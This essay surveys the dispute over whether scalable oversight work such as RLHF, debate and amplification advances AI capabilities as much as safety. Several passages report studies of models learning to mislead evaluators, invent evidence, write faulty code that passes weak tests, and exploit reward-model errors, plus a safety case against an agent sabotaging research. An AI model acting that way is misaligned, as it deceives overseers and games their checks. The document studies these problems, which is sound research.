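# Should alignment researchers study capabilities questions? The dispute in scalable oversight research

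## Scalable oversight and the two sides of the dispute

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that unaided people cannot judge reliably. A developer who trains a model to write software or summarise long reports needs to tell good output from bad, and human judgement is enough only while people can follow the work. Most methods therefore give the human supervisor help from other AI systems. The field grew out of concern about safety, but its methods also tend to make the supervised model better at its job. For that reason, alignment researchers disagree about whether people who worry about advanced AI should do this work, and whether they should publish it if they do.

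### Alignment and capabilities

An AI system's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what people intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) frames the alignment problem as a question: how can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions? A system can be capable but badly aligned, like a skilled model that hides its mistakes, or well aligned but not very capable, like a clumsy model that sincerely tries to help.

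Alignment and capability overlap. The user of a chess program wants it to win, so a stronger program does more of what its user intends. On a loose reading, every gain in skill is therefore also a gain in alignment. The 2018 wording allows that reading because it is about behaviour. One way to avoid the problem is to judge alignment by what a system is trying to do, regardless of how well it succeeds.

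Researchers went on to use the same words as labels for their own work. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. The dispute is about this use of the words as labels for research. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, called the step from systems to research "a fraught endeavor" in *Defining alignment research* (2024) and offered his own definitions. He objects that the effects of research are hard to predict and that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Definitions based on purpose, like the two above, don't require predicting effects, but they leave open whether a project with a safety purpose ends up doing more for capabilities.

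### Why oversight gets harder

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants, illustrates much of the difficulty. People compare or rate a model's outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to define a good answer, but the model is rewarded for answers that people approve of, and approval is a poor guide when people cannot check the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network as "beyond human scale". One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of it to judge how well an AI system is doing it.

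Human oversight can fail well below that scale. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's work, depending on the set-up, while the share of correct work barely rose. In one of the reading set-ups, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

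The models were small and the evaluators were rushed. For the programming task, the researchers also made the reward about as weak as a rushed evaluator by giving it to any program that passed the two simplest tests. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit whatever its judges miss, even when no one is trying to produce a deceptive model. Because of these limits, it does not show that RLHF always has this result.

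### Three proposals from 2018

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for strengthening the judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system states an answer to a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, the judge needs to follow only one line of argument, down to a point small enough to check. By analogy with complexity theory, a judge who can make only quick checks can confirm a solution that someone else has found (the class NP), but with perfect debaters the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many games.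 In a modest first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels, and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance. Without that commitment, the figure was 74.4%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds a more ambitious plan on the method. It outlines an argument that debate training could keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its own company's research, and lists the open problems that stand in the way.

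Iterated amplification builds hard judgements out of easy ones. A person splits a difficult question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. The model then learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together. This makes it a better assistant, so the next team can handle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a fixed program instead of a person. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as it did from the true answers. As the researchers acknowledged, the result doesn't show whether people can split up messier real-world problems.

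Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which applies the reward model of RLHF in steps. A person trains an assistant on a task they can judge, uses it to help evaluate a more capable system on a harder task, and repeats the process. One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person uses these reports to judge the novel. The proposal assumes that for many tasks judging is easier than doing. It leaves open whether one assistant's errors grow into larger errors in the next. David Krueger, a co-author, later raised a related worry in *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*. The argument that a system is safe because its assistant was safe requires a safe assistant to start from, and Krueger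 thought nobody yet knew how to build one.

Scalable oversight research aimed to produce more capable models from the start. Christiano and colleagues wanted to extend training to tasks that people cannot judge, both to let AI systems perform new tasks and to let developers specify complicated goals better, instead of using crude stand-ins that a system can game. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would produce systems about as strong as those trained with no safety measures, so that safe methods could compete with unsafe ones. Developers would have a reason to skip a safety method that left models much weaker.

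### One set of labels, two effects

An example shows why the two effects are hard to separate. Suppose a supervisor compares 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. Alone, the supervisor picks the correct answer 60% of the time. With help from an AI critic, a model that points out flaws in answers, the supervisor picks correctly 90% of the time.

If the supervisor's mistakes fell at random, they would do less harm than the 60% suggests. The truth would still win by 600 votes to 400, and the developer could collect more labels until the noise averaged out. Human mistakes have a pattern, though. Say that half of the wrong answers are plainly wrong, and that the other half are falsehoods that flatter the supervisor's own opinions. The labels might then come out like this:

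| Pairs | Correct picks, alone | Reward gap | Correct picks, with critic | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with a plain mistake | 450 | +2.20 | 480 | +3.18 |
| 500 with a flattering falsehood | 150 | −0.85 | 420 | +1.66 |
| All 1,000 | 600 (60%) | | 900 (90%) | |

The reward gap is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. In a common type of reward model, it equals ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of comparisons that the correct answer wins. Training pushes the model towards the correct answer when the gap is positive and away from it when the gap is negative. The table assumes that the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of pair.

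The supervisor working alone prefers the flattering falsehood in 350 of 500 pairs. Training on those labels teaches the model to flatter, and more labels like them would only reinforce the flattery. With the critic, flattery lowers the model's reward instead of raising it, which improves the model's alignment.

Once training stops rewarding flattery, however, the model has to give correct answers. On questions where it already had the correct answer but gave the supervisor a more welcome one, it only has to give the answer it had. On questions where it did not have the answer, training now strengthens whatever reasoning leads to correct answers, and the model becomes more capable, for any user and any purpose. The same labels produce both effects, so a higher test score afterwards does not show how much of the improvement is honesty and how much is skill.

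The numbers are invented, but an experiment produced similar ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. Unaided, people chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time. After following a debate between two AI models that had the text, they did so 88% of the time. With a single AI adviser that had the text but argued for the wrong answer half of the time, they reached 78%, so 18 of the 28 percentage points gained did not require a debate.

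Critics do not always help as much as this. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results so far "promising but mixed". Debate had helped only where the debaters knew something the judge did not. CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for finding errors, beat individual people, but people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. Critics may also help less as the supervised systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on four games, where every oversight method they tried succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

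*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) provides direct evidence for the gain in skill as well. Its method takes critiques from weaker models, keeps only those that demonstrably improve a stronger model's answer, and trains the stronger model on them. The stronger model's performance rose progressively on several benchmarks. Ngo expects developers to want oversight methods for much the same purpose, to get good training data once unassisted people can no longer label outputs correctly.

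### Three policies

Two terms recur in arguments about what to do. A capabilities externality is the speed-up of general AI progress that safety research causes as a side effect. In the example, it includes the model's extra skill and whatever other developers gain by copying the critic. According to Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), Irving, who later moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute, has written that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress overall. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities, so that safety methods are ready when more capable systems need them. A project with a large externality can still count as differential progress if it advances safety more, but a project that does nothing for safety does not count, however small its externality.

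Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at the AI company Anthropic, distinguished three policies in a comment on Ngo's 2026 essay.

- **Avoid capabilities questions.** Alignment researchers leave alone problems whose solution would mainly make AI systems more able. Krueger leans this way in *Quick thoughts*, where he prefers to align AI systems on simpler tasks that people can competently judge, and a commenter there objects more bluntly to alignment researchers working in an area with "high externalities".
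- **Study them in secret.** Researchers follow the questions where they lead but keep the results from other developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, made its research nondisclosed by default for this reason, though its work was on the theory of intelligent agents and not on oversight.
- **Study them openly.** Researchers ask whatever questions the science requires, including those that look like "just" capabilities questions, and share what they find. This is Marks's own position.

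The list therefore comes from a critic of avoidance and secrecy, and Ngo does not fit neatly into it. He told Marks that he does not endorse limits on the questions researchers may ask. He objects to people who speed up AI in the name of alignment.

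## The case for staying away from capabilities questions

The argument for restraint starts from differential progress, the idea that safety methods have to be ready before dangerous AI systems arrive. Anyone who speeds up AI shortens the time all alignment researchers have left. A safety project that also makes models more capable therefore leaves less time for everyone's work, and only its own results can make up for the loss. They could be valuable enough to do so, but advocates of restraint think they usually are not, because nobody can foresee where an insight will lead and because some of the remaining safety work cannot be hurried.

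### MIRI closes its research

MIRI acted on this reasoning in November 2018, when Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of the institute's research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific gain in safety.

MIRI was trying to replace muddled ideas about intelligence and optimisation with ideas precise enough to reason with. Soares compared two ways this might succeed. One resembles interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so MIRI could safely publish an insight of that sort as widely as possible. The other resembles probability theory, which was central to how researchers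 discovered machine learning, even though it cannot be used alone to recognise a cat in a photograph. An insight like that could open new routes to more capable AI five or ten years later. Soares saw no reliable way to tell beforehand which sort MIRI would find, so he favoured delay, perhaps a very long one.

He acknowledged that the worry weakens if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people, is close. New theory would then have little time to influence how anyone builds it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

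Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. According to Soares, people at MIRI shied away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet worked through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. He concluded that researchers who look only for ideas that are safe to share give up a wide range of ideas that are only *probably* safe, which may include most of the deep ones. This evidence consists of the researchers' own impressions, including his. It counts against avoiding capabilities questions as much as it supports secrecy, because MIRI closed its research partly so that its staff could stop avoiding questions close to capabilities.

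The announcement said the policy would probably make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get comments from outsiders and persuade donors. MIRI also expected to help other researchers less and to spend effort keeping secrets. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

Readers added to the list in their comments on *On MIRI's new research directions*, Rob Bensinger's (2018) forum notice of the change. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, expected it to be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Donald Hobson pointed out that future recruits learn the subject from MIRI's publications. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a research field, but sensible for an institute that wanted only research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity,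 where specialists hesitate to discuss defences in public because doing so might give attackers ideas.

### Why lost years might not come back

The announcement called the task of naming the alignment problem precisely "a serial challenge", because researchers must clear up some confusions before others. In 2022 Soares developed this into a general argument against speeding up AI for the sake of alignment.

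In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each. Extra staff cannot shorten them, because each step depends on the one before.

Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, and that a project could complete all 900 divisible person-years of work but would bring AGI forward by two years. AGI would then arrive after 24 years, when each of the four long pieces was still a year from completion. Without the project, the long pieces would have been finished a year before AGI, and other researchers could have done the divisible work alongside them. The project looks worthwhile only if we count person-years, because it completes 90% of the work and takes away about 8% of the time.

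Some people defend their research by saying that it produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. Soares answered that if alignment is short of serial work, which has to be done in sequence, then extra work that can be done in parallel does not help. He counted theory as serial, since better concepts in mathematics and physics have sometimes had to wait for a new generation of researchers. Studies of how present systems behave are closer to parallel work, because many people can make observations at once. Most experiments in scalable oversight are of this type, so on this view they are a poor reason to shorten the time left for serial work.

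In this model, success depends on whether the theory is finished before AGI arrives. Losing two years is decisive because AGI was due one year after the theory would be finished. If AGI had been due in 10 years or in 60, losing the same two years would have changed nothing. In practice nobody knows either date, so each lost year lowers the chance of success by an amount that has to be estimated from guesses about both.

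Critics also doubted that the serial alignment work can proceed without capabilities research. One commenter argued that theories about minds nobody has built will contain mistakes, and that the way to find them is to build systems that learn as the theory describes. If so, the serial work includes capabilities research, and slowing that research slows alignment too. Others expected large amounts of money and talent to enter alignment once AGI was near. Soares replied that a handful of years would remain at best, too few for a field that needs several rounds of conceptual change, however large it became.

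Soares was fairly positive about theoretical work that might raise capabilities, as long as researchers avoided publishing large advances. In a separate appeal, he asked people to stop pushing the capabilities frontier directly and on purpose, but exempted alignment researchers who did so occasionally and with regret. A reader objected that everyone who saw the appeal would consider themselves exempt.

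MIRI later shifted its effort towards policy and outreach. One reader welcomed *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* on the grounds that capabilities work has to slow down if alignment work cannot speed up, which is reasoning that follows from the serial-time argument.

### A rule that leaves less room for excuses

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a stricter standard, under which safety researchers should aim to minimize their work's side effects on general capabilities. He developed the rule in writings from 2022 and defended it in a forum exchange with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, soon after ChatGPT launched.

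Hendrycks uses "general capabilities" to mean skills such as prediction, reasoning and planning, which improve performance on almost everything. In computer vision, the usual measure is accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because it closely tracks performance on many other visual tasks. Training a classifier to withstand deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so that research passes the test. If such training ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would quickly take it up, and Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should then move to something else. Whether research passes the test therefore depends on its results and can change. The later study *Safetywashing* applied this idea to safety benchmarks.

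He named several areas that pass. One is the search for trojans, hidden behaviours that a model shows only after a secret signal. Another is honesty, which only requires a model to report the beliefs it has. He separates this from truthfulness, which also requires accurate beliefs about the world, and accuracy is a capability. He criticised OpenAI's alignment team, arguing that its approach to scalable oversight, as carried out, "mostly serves to make models generally better at programming".

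Hendrycks agrees that the final test of a project is how much it improves safety relative to capabilities, but he does not trust researchers to judge this case by case. They are uncertain about the effects of their work, have strong incentives to make models more powerful, compete with one another, and are good at rationalizing what they already want to do. He argues that a large field can follow a measurable target more reliably than it can make thousands of honest judgements. He acknowledges that researchers will sometimes miss the target and that he might be unusually risk-averse.

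Christiano thought the rule would exclude too much. Companies hesitate to deploy models that are unreliable or confidently wrong, so research that fixes those faults in practice will make AI products more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value and general capability are different. He acknowledged that safer systems reach the market sooner, but he considered that effect very small and argued that objecting to every such effect would rule out even public discussion of AI risk.

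Christiano preferred to score a project as its safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration it causes, where *X* is the exchange rate between the two. He would choose a project with 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities over one with 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. The first project scores 10 − *X* and the second scores 1, so the first scores higher whenever *X* is below 9. Soares's argument amounts to a claim that *X* is very high when the safety progress is of the parallel kind. Christiano was sympathetic, though, to the view that researchers should not build bigger models just to study safety problems sooner, since they could do that work when the models arrived anyway.

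### How much acceleration is at stake

Christiano also expected that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He guessed that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers should add less than that, since they are not trying to speed up progress.

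The estimate depends on how much a typical safety researcher does for capabilities. If 10% more researchers bring 3% more speed, then speed grows roughly as the number of researchers to the power 0.31. With one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, that gives:

| Safety researcher's contribution to capabilities, compared with a capabilities researcher's | Speed-up of AI progress | Time lost if AGI was ten years away |
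|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3% | 12 days |
| Three tenths | 1.0% | 5 weeks |
| The same | 3.3% | 4 months |
| Ten times as much | 26% | 2 years |

Christiano's figure therefore holds if safety researchers contribute less than about 30% as much as capabilities researchers. Even if they contributed equally, the theory would still be finished before AGI in Soares's toy model, in which AGI is 26 years away and the theory takes 25. Progress would have to speed up by 4% to eliminate that one-year margin.

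The disagreement is over the last row. An average can hide a few projects with enormous effects, and another commenter thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI had come from safety researchers, with Christiano's early work on human feedback as a prime example. Hendrycks argued that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, had led to ChatGPT being released considerably earlier and had drawn billions of dollars into the field. Christiano answered that if safety-minded people had accelerated AI, they had done so mainly by training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. He did not count that as a by-product of safety research, because it was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities. He called his estimate rough and said that particular cases should be judged on their facts.

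### Problems that companies will fix anyway

A newer form of the argument applies even if safety research does not make models smarter. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they may allow the release anyway.

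If a company is holding back a powerful model because it visibly ignores instructions, a safety researcher who fixes this lets the model come out earlier, which leaves less time for the problems that nobody in charge has noticed. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, those that leaders can easily recognize, has low or even negative expected value. He also argues that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because it gives leaders a reason to wait. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the concentration of power that could follow if AI systems coordinate far better than people do, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before they can be trusted to help with safety research.

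Dai's argument assumes that leaders hold back a system when they understand its problems. One reader doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving Grok, the company's chatbot. If leaders release systems despite known flaws, fixing a flaw improves the system without bringing its release forward. So the argument is strongest for companies that are careful about the risks they can see.

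As Dai restates it, Christiano's defence of RLHF is that solving an obscure problem can require solving a visible one first. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they try to supervise much stronger ones. Dai questions how closely the problems are linked, and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected instead that progress on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. RLHF was also his main example. An experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to get evaluators to accept wrong answers, shows how this can happen.

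In 2026 a commenter who writes as Raemon used the argument against Marks in the discussion below *What just happened?*. Raemon argued that AI companies have their own reasons to solve legible problems and will eventually do so. If safety researchers solve them early, capabilities also advance early, so everyone has no more time to use the solutions than before, and less time beforehand to think about harder and less profitable problems. Raemon accepted that most of this thinking might fail, but said it would at least identify some dead ends. There could also be exceptions, for instance if progress now prevents a more abrupt jump later. Without a specific argument of that kind, Raemon expected commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless".

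Another commenter replied that this conflates two levels of visibility. A problem can be visible enough for a company to want to fix it, but not nearly visible enough for the world to coordinate a pause until it is fixed. Only the higher level guarantees time to finish the work later. Companies would work on problems between the two levels but might not solve them before the next model, so starting early on those can matter a good deal. The commenter did accept a weaker version of Raemon's point, that the more visible a problem is, the more other people will respond to it and the less difference any one researcher makes.

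### Results that researchers held back

Several people in the field have practised restraint, though most of what is known comes from recollections in the same discussion.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly improves performance on many problems. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew of the technique more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise it widely, out of concern about accelerating capabilities. Leo Gao was among those who pressed EleutherAI, an open research collective, to keep quiet about it. Gao, who later worked at OpenAI, now finds it unclear whether this made any difference and is not sure he would do it again. He told Ngo that the episode was not great evidence for restraint.

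The scaling laws paper, published by OpenAI in 2020, showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. Ngo had first cited it as work that Dario Amodei, who led it and later co-founded Anthropic, was unwilling to hold back. A commenter replied that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months, and that a well-placed source had said Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim but was still puzzled that a paper could be published against its team leader's wishes.

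Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it private because it feared speeding up a race. Amodei has said so in an interview, though the commenter who raised the case wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake. Christiano had given a similar account in his exchange with Hendrycks, saying that Anthropic used an assistant very similar to ChatGPT for research and barely publicized it, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money.

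None of these decisions held an idea back for long. Chain-of-thought prompting spread, the scaling laws appeared in print, and OpenAI launched its own chatbot. A few months' delay could still be worthwhile if time is as scarce as Soares believes, but nobody has shown how much delay these decisions caused. One group's restraint delays an idea only until another group has the same idea, which is likely to happen soon if the idea is simple.

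### What restraint cost

Anthropic may have lost a great deal by not releasing Claude earlier. One commenter thought an earlier release could have given Claude the public standing ChatGPT has now, and Anthropic more political influence. Another wished Anthropic had released its chatbot first.

Smaller groups made other sacrifices. Jan Kulveit is a member of ACS, a Prague group that studies the alignment of complex systems. At its first retreat, in early 2023, members discussed how the lack of a scratchpad to think in limited language models. They also discussed harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps, as an obvious thing to build. Scratchpads and harnesses have since become standard. The group saw them as easy ways to advance capabilities, wrote nothing about them, and continued its theoretical work. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken", Kulveit wrote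 to Ngo. Had ACS pursued the ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become better known. Instead, it struggled to keep people and find money. A reader found records of about $2 million in grants to the group. Kulveit replied that the difficulties were mostly in 2023–25 and that funding has increased since.

One problem is that outsiders cannot verify restraint. Another commenter said that a person who turned down a job at an AI company looks much like a person who would never have been offered one. Someone suggested that researchers publish a hash of each withheld idea, a short code that reveals nothing but lets them prove later what they had written. Another reader had considered this but gave up, because showing that an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments for something they did not intend to pursue.

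Wentworth found the complaint odd, because people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone should not need compensation for declining to hasten it. Kulveit agreed in principle but thought few people can keep this up. He argued that under steady pressure from money and status, most people's beliefs shift until the rewarded option seems harmless. Ngo was content for the community to stay smaller if it gave people credit for work they chose not to do.

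Avoiding capabilities questions can also leave researchers with a poorer understanding of their subject. The commenter who had questioned Soares's serial work described trying many ideas for improving AI systems and finding that nearly all failed or already existed. A newcomer who avoided such tests would understand less and probably overestimate how close AGI was, since untested ideas tend to look promising. One reply accepted most of this and recommended testing the ideas but keeping any real advance private.

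The same commenter imagined that the fifth of capabilities researchers most worried about AI all moved to alignment. He guessed that progress would slow by 5 to 10%, and Christiano's figures give about 7%. But the people still building the systems would be less worried about AI, and they would have fewer colleagues to tell them when to take the danger seriously.

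## How oversight research led to chat assistants, and whether that did harm

RLHF is the main test case in the argument over whether alignment researchers should avoid capabilities work. In about five years it went from a safety experiment with video games to use in a mass-market product. Its developers gave safety reasons at nearly every stage, and their critics now cite this history as evidence that such reasons can justify almost anything.

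### From video games to summaries

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. Christiano expected this simple method to run into trouble because the consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to judge. He wanted to build it anyway, so that researchers could then improve it with techniques such as iterated amplification.

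The first version appeared in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which started from tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a good reward. The researchers connected the gaming of cruder rewards to worries about misaligned AI, and thought that a way to communicate people's actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing those worries.

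In their experiments, an AI agent played Atari games or controlled a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, converting scores into probabilities with the formula used for reward gaps in the earlier AI critic example. To allow for human error, the researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a far better clip had at most a 95% chance of being picked.

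The agent learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, with people judging less than 1% of what it did. It also learned new behaviours from about an hour of feedback, including a backflip, for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand. This removed the objection that human feedback takes too much time.

The move to language took longer than planned. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but he later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Irving built a larger team at OpenAI, and that team completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. In a 2020 follow-up, OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise text and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

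The summarisation work also contained a safety result. A model trained too hard against a learned reward starts to exploit the reward's mistakes, and the researchers measured how far they could optimise before this happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a critic of Christiano's approach, praised them for anticipating the breakdown and measuring it, which he called unprecedented at the time. Others at OpenAI later worked on summarising whole books, which was closer to the original purpose of scalable oversight because a person cannot easily judge such summaries directly.

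### Models that follow instructions

By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that Schulman's safety argument was roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Leo Gao remembers telling those involved that this was obviously a poor explanation of how the work would help. The browsing stayed unreliable, but OpenAI could reuse the project's question-and-answer format and code.

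InstructGPT had a more explicit alignment purpose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called GPT-3's objective misaligned because the model had learned to predict the next word on a web page, not to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They set out to correct this in three steps.

First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and a reward model learned from these. Finally, the language model trained to maximise

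reward − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + γ × (log-likelihood of ordinary text).

The middle term compares the probabilities that the model gives to its own response before and after this last training step. It penalises the model for moving far from the version that imitated people, which makes it harder for the model to exploit errors in the reward model. The last term keeps the model practising its original task of predicting text. Without it, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests. The researchers called such losses an "alignment tax", and adding the term recovered most of them.

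The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

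These results apply to a limited kind of alignment. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but much more toxic when prompted to be toxic. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and they described the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

In a footnote to *What just happened?*, Ngo passes on a caution from the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes that the result of the comparison with a model over 100 times larger is probably overfit, because InstructGPT was trained on labellers' feedback and then judged by labellers. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this with a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model had therefore not just learned the tastes of particular people. But the second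 group came from the same vendors and did the same kind of paid work, so the model may still have learned what labellers reward rather than what users need. Ngo first wrote that the caution did not change his point much, but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the factor of 100.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and that aligning existing models was, for their customers, a better investment than training larger ones. They considered this good for safety because, like the inventors of debate, they wanted safe methods to be competitive. But a competitive method is also attractive to a company that has no interest in safety.

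### Assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), stated its motive in its title. It aimed for an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, a standard the InstructGPT team borrowed. The researchers argued that most earlier alignment work had been narrow or speculative because highly capable, general-purpose AI systems did not yet exist. They said large language models had changed this, so it was time to "tackle alignment directly".

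Ngo objects to the order of events. Anthropic had no general assistant whose behaviour needed correcting, so its researchers built one to have something to align. A second paper then applied RLHF to the assistant, and Anthropic later replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback. Ngo finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. The description is more reasonable if alignment researchers need a realistic system to study and would otherwise have had to wait for a less careful company to build it. The whole dispute depends on questions like whether they would have had to wait.

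The same sequence occurred at DeepMind after Irving arrived from OpenAI. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, which Ngo quotes, Irving challenged chief executive Demis Hassabis's view that language models had limited value because they lack contact with the physical world. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the work on Sparrow, a chat model trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as a way to better align dialogue agents using human judgements. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said that unmodified language models were not very compelling to talk to and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". According to Ngo, Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini.

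OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A researcher who had been on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and it also used ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and UBS analysts thought this made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

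### Christiano's defence of the work

Christiano published his retrospective on 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, and said he still stood behind his work on RLHF. He mainly argues that researchers make progress by solving real problems one at a time. A proposal to fix a hypothetical flaw in RLHF persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. He adds that debate and recursive reward modelling need the same techniques as RLHF, since both learn a reward from an expensive judge. A community that avoids everything useful may also avoid engineering altogether, and then struggle to implement its own proposals.

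He thought researchers should be able to name an important failure that their work helps to prevent, such as a model that fails to give users information it has. He did not claim that every advance in RLHF is an advance in alignment.

Some critics say that RLHF hides problems by removing their symptoms. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or give a model a weak judge on purpose and let a stronger judge check the results. Wen and colleagues later did something similar by using rushed evaluators. Their experiment supports both sides, because RLHF created the problem and also made it possible to study. Christiano also doubted that leaving superficial faults in place would push companies towards deeper solutions, and expected them to use some cruder fix instead.

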